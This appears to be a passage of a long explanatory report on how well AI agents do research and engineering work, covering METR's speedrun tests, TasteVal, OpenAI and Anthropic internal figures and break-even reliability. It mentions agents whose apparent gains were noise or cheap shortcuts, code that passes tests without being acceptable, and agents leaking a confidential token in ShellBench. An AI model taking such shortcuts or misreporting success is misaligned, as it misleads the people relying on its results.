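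METR then set six models to work on the record from March 2026, a run of about 86 seconds, with up to $10,000 each for model use and chips. If *A*(*x*) is the percentage speedup an agent has found after spending *x* dollars, its expenditure horizon is the *x* at which

*A*(*x*) = *x* / 2,500

Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300. At that level of spending it had found a speedup of 1.3%, a little over a second, which is what people would have found for the same money. Below $3,300, the agent found larger speedups than people would have for the same money. Above it, the agent's progress nearly stopped. Its final solution was only about 1.5% faster, while $10,000 of human work would be expected to yield a 4% speedup. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains were noise that disappeared when METR timed the programs again.

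These dollar figures are uncertain. If people pay $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they pay $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The agents' costs also include chips for experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, while the human figure excludes chips. METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less. On the other hand, some of the agents' gains were worth little. One came from stopping training the first time the model reached the target quality. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that make up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's.

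Newer models seem to stall later. The AI company Prime Intellect runs agents on another track of the contest, where they try to reach the target quality in fewer steps by changing only the training algorithm and its settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reports that the company's agents, using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, reached 2,930 steps and beat the human mark of 2,990, but only after about 10,000 training runs. The company's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers a larger test, in which 18 models started from 3,290 steps and were compared with a human record of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps in a day and 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 41% of the gap in the first day and 82% by the end. GPT-5.5 closed 8% in about a day.

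### Choosing the next experiment

An engineer with a fast coding agent still has to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from coding. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the result. The Researcher reads the report and proposes the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time.

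The test has eight open-ended problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that no model can train on them. They published a similar problem that is not in the test. In it, the Researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and has to choose 500 million of them to train a small model. The text includes cookie notices and spam, and there is over a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu, but all nine languages count equally in the score. Removing the junk and repeating the Zulu text are obvious first ideas, but it is hard to decide how much to remove and how often to repeat.

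Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem in the Researcher's role, with the same coding agent and limits, after being paid to study the field. The best attempt on each problem became the standard.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the best expert reaches in 40, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, meaning it matched the best expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. There were only eight problems, so a wide interval is expected. The standard was demanding because it compared the average of the model's six runs with the best human attempt. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chips, and an expert's run cost $9,123.

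The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final result, regardless of how soon the model reached it, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of a speed-up. The rates can differ because progress on such problems slows down over time. Suppose an expert scores 95 at hour 20 and 100 at hour 40. A model whose scores are 5% higher throughout would reach about 100 at hour 20, giving it a multiplier of 2 for a result that is 5% better. The three-month figure is more relevant to a firm that wants the same result sooner, and the 14.6-month figure is a better guide to how far agents will go beyond what people can do.

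### Why the two results seem to disagree

METR found that agents fell behind people after a few thousand dollars, and three months later Jaffe and Sherburn found an agent ahead of the best experts. The two tests differ in nearly every respect:

| | NanoGPT speedrun | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5.5 |
| Starting point | A program that people had improved for two years | A new problem with a deliberately weak first solution |
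| Agent's budget | Up to $10,000 | 40 hours of chip time, $282 in all for Opus 5.5 |
| Human side | Estimated cost of past records | Best expert attempt under the same limits |
| Success | Equal speedup for the same money | Equal score with less chip time |

Part of the difference comes from which model was tested. Opus 4.8 also took TasteVal and had a multiplier of 0.84, slightly below the best expert. The definition of success accounts for little, because measuring success in dollars would have made Opus 5.5 look even better.

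The starting point probably matters most. METR estimated that each 1% improvement to NanoGPT took people about eight times as much work when the change was original as when they copied it from elsewhere. By March 2026 contributors had used up most of what they could copy. On a new problem, known techniques still bring large gains, and an agent that has read most of the literature can combine them quickly. Both results fit an agent that is better than people at finding and combining known improvements and worse at finding new ones. Most engineers outside the leading AI companies work on problems that nobody has spent two years optimizing, so TasteVal's starting point is more realistic for them.

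### Which parts of the loop agents do at expert level

Agents write the code for a well-defined experiment at or above expert level. TasteVal's experts wrote no code. Having a single Opus 4.8 agent both choose and code the experiments had no clear effect on its multiplier and cost about half as much.

AI agents are also at that level in tuning, as long as a program can score the result. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the NanoGPT program. The gains are limited by how much room for improvement is left, which was about 1% on a program that people had already tuned heavily.

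The best agents have outperformed experts at choosing experiments under favorable conditions, such as TasteVal's quick scoring with little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This drop overstates the effect of hiding the rule because the experts always had it, and four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. Still, the agent usually responded sensibly, guessing what the hidden test contained and building its own from public data.

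The models were worse than experts at telling a real gain from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. *rTaste* (2026) cites similar findings that research agents are poor at judging whether they have enough evidence. It also notes that TasteVal, like most such tests, gives the agent a problem instead of letting it choose one.

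There is little evidence on whether agents can come up with original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the final solutions by novelty, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' solutions, 72% of which combined published techniques and 20% of which followed an existing recipe. Forty hours of chip time may be too little to invent something new, so TasteVal can't show whether agents are less original than experts. The speedrun is more informative, because many of the later human records came from new ideas, while its maintainer thought the agents were mostly adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 did find one improvement he admired, a faster way of loading data.

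None of these tests covers deciding what to measure, because the researchers do that themselves. METR tested this skill separately in November by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

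## What AI agents achieve in real research and engineering work

Benchmark designers choose problems that come with complete instructions and a way to score the answer, but people at work also give agents requests that are vague, impossible or dependent on a broken tool. In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published figures on how agents handle the work of the companies' own staff, and METR has tried to time people who work with AI.

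### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI explained its method in September 2026. It goes roughly like this:

1. A researcher gives a coding agent a task, such as finding out why a training run has slowed down.
2. A second agent, the classifier, goes through the session and estimates how long the task would have taken a person.
3. The classifier looks for evidence of how the task turned out and whether the researcher had to step in. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome.
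4. OpenAI groups the tasks by estimated length and works out the success rate for each month. It drops any figure that rests on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including the people who build the infrastructure, so the tasks cover much of what machine learning engineers do.

On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, coding agents' estimated unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison and that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents.

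Agents finish many more tasks when somebody helps. In the six months before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, the 35% of these tasks that agents finished alone were less than half of their successes, so they finished more than 70% in total. This estimate is rough because the method had changed by October, but it suggests that a firm with an engineer available to help could already hand over twice as many long tasks as one that leaves agents to work alone.

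The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI published the rates for monitoring, launching and serving code, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, gives two more:

| Task | Unaided success, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
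| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives completion rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents do best at reading something and reporting on it, and worst at building something that other software depends on. Task length probably explains part of this, since answering a question usually takes less time than building an environment.

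The 79% success rate for monitoring may also overstate the agents' ability. If most training runs go smoothly, an agent that always reports "no problem" will usually be right. An overall success rate doesn't show how often the agent notices a fault when there is one, which is what an engineer would want to know.

### What the staff do with agents

The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The heaviest tenth of users went from more than $7,000 a day to at least $23,000. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for contributors to the NanoGPT contest, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of a skilled person's work. The AI figures are list prices, and OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models. According to EconoTimes, part of the rise can come from switching to more expensive models.

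By October the average researcher ran agents for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). At the daily peak, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over a tenth had at least 16. Running time is weak evidence of useful work, because a stuck agent can run just as long as one that is making progress.

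Researchers at OpenAI now seem to ask their colleagues for less technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. This is more convincing evidence than most of the usage figures because nobody was skipping office hours to make agents look good.

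OpenAI asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, agents multiply a team's output by about 1.7. That is a crude estimate, since the question was hypothetical and a team's output isn't proportional to its size. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

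Researchers still credited people with nearly all of the important ideas. Those who worked on pretraining, the main round of training on text, attributed every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed about two months later, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring named only human ideas for both models. These accounts may understate the agents' share, because people tend to remember their own contributions best. But high-level planning was also only a tiny part of the agents' output in OpenAI's usage data.

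The staff also described some of the agents' output as "AI slop" and said that work that looked finished could contain serious mistakes. They thought they were better than the agents at judging which ideas to pursue, though one researcher had "no confidence" that this advantage would last.

### A time horizon from four success rates

METR's method, which fits a logistic curve on the logarithm of task length, can turn OpenAI's four success rates into a rough time horizon for real work. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the two-to-four-hour group is about 2.8 hours and that of the four-to-eight-hour group is about 5.7 hours, twice as long.

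| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds of success at 2.8 hours | −1.21 | −0.16 |
| Log odds of success at 5.7 hours | −1.90 | −0.62 |
| Fall in log odds per doubling | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 0.8 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In October the log odds of success were −0.16 on tasks of 2.8 hours, and they rise by 0.46 each time the task length halves. A 50% chance of success means log odds of zero, which takes about a third of a halving, shortening the task to 2.2 hours. An 80% chance means log odds of 1.39, which takes 3.4 halvings and shortens the task to 16 minutes.

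On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The agents improved most on long tasks, which they had almost always failed. This flattened the line relating success rate to task length, so shortening a task now helps less.

However, a line through two points is a rough fit, and the 80% horizon lies far outside the data. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, and at 37% it would have been about 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would have stayed between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in both cases. So the claim that the 80% horizon barely grew could easily be wrong, because a change of two percentage points is enough to nearly double it or shrink it.

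Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* also estimates the 80% horizon at 16 minutes, using the shorter tasks in OpenAI's series. But that estimate includes an upward adjustment for requests that no agent could have fulfilled and for tools that failed. Without the adjustment the horizon would be shorter, so the line through two points slightly overestimates it.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. By Naam's reading, Google's agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes. The chart covers only one period, so it has no trend to extrapolate.

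### Do benchmarks overstate real work?

Naam uses these figures to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He estimates benchmark time horizons for current models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. Naam extrapolates that rule to the newest models and gets an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the real one for OpenAI (about nine hours instead of 16 minutes) and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that the gap is growing, because the real 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the charts would imply.

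The gap doesn't depend much on his conversion. METR found in November that the best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on its new tasks. If their 80% horizon is a quarter of that, as it was for Claude Mythos Preview, it is about seven hours, still 25 times as long as 16 minutes.

Some of the gap arises because the two measures count different people's time. METR's contractors start a task with little background, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time of a researcher who knows the code, METR's 27-hour task could be a 2.7-hour task at OpenAI, close to the 2.2 hours in the table above. This could explain nearly the whole gap at the 50% level, but would leave a factor of about three at the 80% level. However, ten is the top of the range, and OpenAI's staff probably use stronger models than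 the public ones METR tested, which makes the true gap larger than it looks.

Changes in what people delegate also distort the trend. Suppose researchers give agents 80 routine tasks and 20 unfamiliar ones in March, and the agents succeed on 30% of the routine tasks and 5% of the unfamiliar ones, for an overall success rate of 25%. By October the agents succeed on 70% and 20%, but researchers now trust them enough to hand over 50 tasks of each kind. The overall rate is then 45%, although it would have been 60% with the old mixture. The bias can also run the other way, if researchers learn which requests are hopeless and stop making them. OpenAI's warning about changing tasks applies to both biases, and nobody outside the company can tell which was stronger.

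The choice of 80% as the success threshold matters most. If 15 in every 100 requests fail whatever their length, because the request was unclear or a tool broke, the agent must get 94% of the rest right to succeed on 80, but only 59% to succeed on 50. A modest number of unavoidable failures would therefore keep the 80% horizon short for a long time, even if agents improved quickly. Naam's adjustment removes some of these failures. But an engineer who hands over a task has to deal with a failure whoever caused it, so the unadjusted figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to rely on an agent.

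Whether Naam is right that real progress is much slower than the charts show depends on the success rate. At 50%, the doubling time for OpenAI's agents was about five months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's tests. Going from 2.2 hours to 27 takes 3.6 doublings, so at that pace OpenAI's agents would reach 27 hours on real tasks around the spring of 2028, a year and a half after models did so in METR's tests. At an 80% success rate, there is no good basis for a date yet.

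### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Anthropic figures reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair.

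Anthropic's measure comes closer to an outcome-level specification than OpenAI's, because the person gives only a broad request. It is also easier to meet, since the person may help along the way. Anthropic weights each kind of task by the share of people's working time it takes, which keeps large numbers of trivial tasks from inflating the result. But Claude did part of the rating, and none of the kinds of work Anthropic measured ran without people.

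Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2025. It warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. A METR note is titled *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.1, and taking a logarithm is a common way to account for diminishing returns to extra work.

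Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. That is far above OpenAI's 35% on long tasks five months later. The companies have different staff, models and definitions of success, so the gap mainly shows how much such figures depend on who measures them and how.

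Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates. They say that Mythos, the company's strongest model in the spring, makes them about four times as productive as normal. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this claim, taken literally, means that the company would be as well off with no AI and a staff that did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. The post concludes that this is very unlikely.

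By the autumn, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. If they were, their answer to OpenAI's headcount question should have been that they would give up 11 of every 12 colleagues to keep the model. These figures come from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers of this kind.

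A twelvefold speedup on part of a job can produce a much smaller speedup overall. If AI makes 55% of someone's work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. The person works only about twice as fast, and further speedups on the 55% would add little.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

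METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure dropped to 1.4.

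The estimate depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit an unchanged rate of progress with one jump at Mythos, but not once the internal models are included. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who made one of the earliest estimates of the 2025 doubling time, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

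METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says in its opening note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check the estimate. METR was free to publish its conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster. He also wrote that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

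Anthropic said in the public version of an August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR and Anthropic seem to agree on the figure, apart from rounding, but they differ on what it should trigger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

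The main rival explanation is faster growth in spending and other inputs. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which this growth appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both can be right, because companies can also spend more on staff, data, experiments and the agents themselves. If spending on agents counts as an input, what Imas and Garicano attribute to spending overlaps with what METR attributes to AI. The economists' analysis doesn't establish how much of the acceleration came from AI.

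Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this, although METR suggested other reasons, such as Anthropic's models being less tuned to benchmarks than others. OpenAI's progress also looks steadier. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured across the industry from late 2024. That would be a speed-up of less than a fifth, though the two versions use different benchmarks.

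For a forecast about engineers, the cause matters more than the exact multiple. If progress came mostly from spending, it will slow when budgets stop growing so quickly, but if it came mostly from agents, better agents will bring the next ones sooner. METR's access makes its guess of 80% the best available evidence on this, but the assessment was not a controlled experiment. Its main figures all concern well-specified tasks, so they leave out much of what an engineer does before a task is well specified.

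### Timing people with and without AI

METR found in a randomized trial in early 2025 that self-reports are a weak measure of how much AI helps. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

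Joel Becker of METR discussed this trial alongside the time horizon in a 2025 talk for AI Engineer, because the time horizon showed rapid progress while the trial found that AI slowed programmers down. Both results could be true because they measure different things. An agent succeeds on a benchmark by passing a program's tests on a self-contained task. Programmers in the trial had to write code that fitted a large, mature project, which they already knew well enough to work on quickly without AI. The trial also provides little evidence about the models of 2026, which are far stronger.

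METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but by February 2026 it had concluded that the design no longer worked. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's main reason, which is that many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the trial measures those who gain least. The developers' choice of tasks creates the same bias. A developer with one task that AI would do in ten minutes and another where it is useless has a strong incentive to submit only the second, and the trial then finds that AI saves no time.

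METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who applied. Its timings became hard to interpret when developers ran several agents at once. If someone supervises three agents for an hour, it is unclear whether each task took an hour or 20 minutes.

The raw estimates from this second round were an 18% speed-up for developers who had also been in the first trial and a 4% speed-up for new recruits, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Forecasters who still cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI are using a result that METR considers out of date, though there is no equally clear estimate to replace it.

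Speed may also be the wrong thing to measure. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become to themselves, their team or their managers. An agent might build a dashboard in 20 minutes that would have taken an engineer two days. If nobody would have spent two days on it, the dashboard was not worth two days of work, and counting the hours saved would greatly overstate the benefit. Some of the twelvefold gains at Anthropic could be of this kind.

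METR's pilot of November 30, 2026 avoids most of these difficulties. METR gave every participant eight hours of their own working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had AI, so fewer people had a reason to refuse. Participants couldn't choose a task that suited the tool. Running several agents at once didn't confuse the timing, because METR counted the person's hours and looked at the result.

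The task is verifiable and of the kind that agents do best, so a newer model would probably help less with work such as agreeing with product managers on what to measure. The test also compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure the gain over using no AI. If METR repeats the test with each new model, it can multiply the ratios to get the total gain since Opus 4.6. For example, if each of three successive models made people 1.5 times as fast as the one before, they would end up about 3.4 times as fast on this problem, unless they ran out of ways to speed up the script first.

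## When stating only the outcome is enough

An engineer who states only the outcome relies on the agent being able to do the work, on it filling in whatever the request leaves out much as the engineer would have, and on somebody being able to tell whether the result is good. METR's test tasks meet the last two conditions by design, because the instructions are complete and a program scores the result, but real requests rarely come with complete instructions or automatic scoring.

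Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the firm with the complaints asks for a classifier that misses at most 1 in 1,000 safety hazards. The request omits nothing important, and the firm has 3,000 labelled hazards to test with, but the agent isn't able to build a classifier that misses fewer than 1 in 200. The firm will find this out from the test, having lost a few hours and a small fee.

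Suppose the classifier is accurate enough but sends every complaint to another company's model. The firm has promised customers that their letters stay in-house, but nobody put this promise in the request because everyone at the firm takes it for granted. Checking works here too, since anyone who reads the other company's first bill will see what happened.

Finally, suppose the agent builds an excellent classifier that respects all the firm's wishes, but the firm has only 40 labelled hazards. The classifier gets all 40 right. A classifier that missed 5% of hazards would also get all 40 right 13% of the time, so the firm can't tell which it has. A stronger model would help with the first problem and perhaps with the second, but it wouldn't give the firm more labelled hazards.

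### What requests leave out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. It covered three jobs (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), with 20 plausible requirements for each. For example, a travel adviser should mention visas when a trip crosses a border. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and the combinations rotated so that every requirement appeared in some prompts and was missing from others.

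Leaving out a requirement made the models 22.6% less accurate on it, on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. The visa reminder is conditional, as are most of the rules that make complaints hard to sort.

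Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the prompts grew longer. Moving to a newer version of the same model also reduced accuracy by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim, even with the same prompts.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably cope better with long instructions, but omissions remain common. ShellBench, a November 2026 test, gives agents personal errands involving emails, calendars, receipts and chats, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. About 10% of the attempts that produced broadly the right result broke at least one safety requirement. Agents missed things that few people would think to mention in a request.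 They failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases, and in 18.6% of attempts at a task about handing over a laptop, they failed to recognize and hide a confidential bank token.

### Code that passes the tests

Programmers can check results unusually well because they can run automatic tests. METR (2026) examined the gap between passing the tests and being acceptable. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects in which an agent changes the code and a program tests the change. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written each one. Most of the changes had passed the tests.

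The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. To measure that inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore gave a model a score of 50% if the maintainers approved 34% of its changes. Some of the AI changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem.

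The agents in METR's comparison had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025. Although the comparison is unfair to agents, it is relevant here because someone who states only the outcome also hopes to get acceptable code in one attempt with no feedback.

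Tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI reviewed coding benchmarks and found that a project's problem descriptions, accepted code and tests don't always match, because people wrote them for colleagues in the middle of a long discussion. A test written for one solution can reject another that works, though METR found this in only 1 of the 27 problems it checked.

### Break-even reliability

How reliable an agent has to be depends on what its failures cost. Let *H* be the cost of having a person do the task, *A* the agent's fee, *C* the cost of checking the result and *p* the chance that the agent succeeds. The firm pays *A* + *C* every time, and pays *H* as well whenever the check finds a failure and a person has to redo the work. Delegation is cheaper when

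*A* + *C* + (1 − *p*)*H* < *H*, or *p* > (*A* + *C*)/*H*

If *H* is $300, *A* is $20 and *C* is $75, the break-even reliability is 95/300, or 32%.

That assumes a perfect check. Suppose instead that a share *s* of the failures gets past the check, and that each of these costs *L* later on. An average failure now costs (1 − *s*)*H* + *sL*, and delegation pays when

*p* > 1 − (*H* − *A* − *C*) / ((1 − *s*)*H* + *sL*)

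If 20% of failures get through and each costs $3,000, an average failure costs 0.8 × $300 + 0.2 × $3,000, or $840. Delegation saves $205 before counting failures, so the firm can afford failures in 205/840, or 24%, of its tasks. The break-even reliability is therefore 76%. If the firm doesn't check at all, it saves $280 before failures but each failure costs $3,000, and the figure rises to 91%. The loss from an unnoticed failure makes a large difference:

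| Cost of each unnoticed failure | Break-even if the check catches 80% | Break-even with no check |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 53% | 72% |
| $3,000 | 76% | 91% |
| $30,000 | 97% | 99% |

In a note on the limits of its time horizon, METR (2026) says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The bottom row shows an otherwise ordinary task that needs such a rate because an unnoticed mistake costs 100 times as much as having a person do the work.

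The agent's own price matters little. If the agent were free, the two figures in the $3,000 row would fall only to 73% and 90%. Agents are also already cheap. Playtech.ro's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports that VentureBeat planted five kinds of bug in a real program and gave each model three tries at each. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of 15 tries for about $89, or roughly $6 a try, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 9 of 15 for about $29, or roughly $2 a try. The $4 difference would pay for less than two minutes of an engineer's time at $150 an hour.

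All four models in that test fixed the simplest bug every time, and none ever fixed the hardest, in which two errors hid each other. An agent with a 60% success rate may therefore succeed nearly every time on some tasks and never on others. Knowing in advance which kind of bug it had would help the firm more than a slightly better model.

The same arithmetic shows when to stop checking. In the $3,000 example, a $75 check cuts the average cost of a failure by $2,160, from $3,000 to $840, so it is worth doing as long as the agent fails more than 75/2,160, or about 3.5%, of the time. The firm should therefore delegate with checks once the agent's success rate passes 76%, and drop the checks at about 96.5%. To be reasonably sure that the agent has reached 96.5%, the firm needs about 85 thorough checks in a row without a failure. Strictly speaking, it should restart the count whenever the model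 changes.

Checking may also get harder as agents improve. METR expects that agents needing half as many human interventions will tend to fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

### Errors over many steps

A long job gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all 20 steps of a job right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it needs about 99.5% per step.

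Real agents do better than this when they can spot their own mistakes. An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs four in five of its errors leaves an error behind in only 1% of steps, which raises its chance of completing a 20-step job from 36% to 82%. A crashed program is easy to spot, but it is harder to notice that a data pipeline is silently dropping every complaint with a photo attached, and the classifier trained on the remaining complaints may appear to work well.

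Average scores also don't show how consistent an agent is. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was right in all five attempts on 62.5% of the questions in a benchmark of analysts' work. Its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it never got the other questions right, to 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once. Agents at those two extremes would perform very differently on a report that somebody needs every week. In ShellBench, even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

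### Asking for a result and nothing else

Some people already give AI only the outcome they want. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. From that single prompt, the model used the code of two existing apps to work out how to control the lights, and wrote six games. Mollick also told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects cities are planning, then read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issue.

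The requests look alike, but Mollick could quickly judge the games by playing them, while it will take up to a year to find out whether the business earns $20,000. Even then, it would be hard to say whether another idea would have done better.

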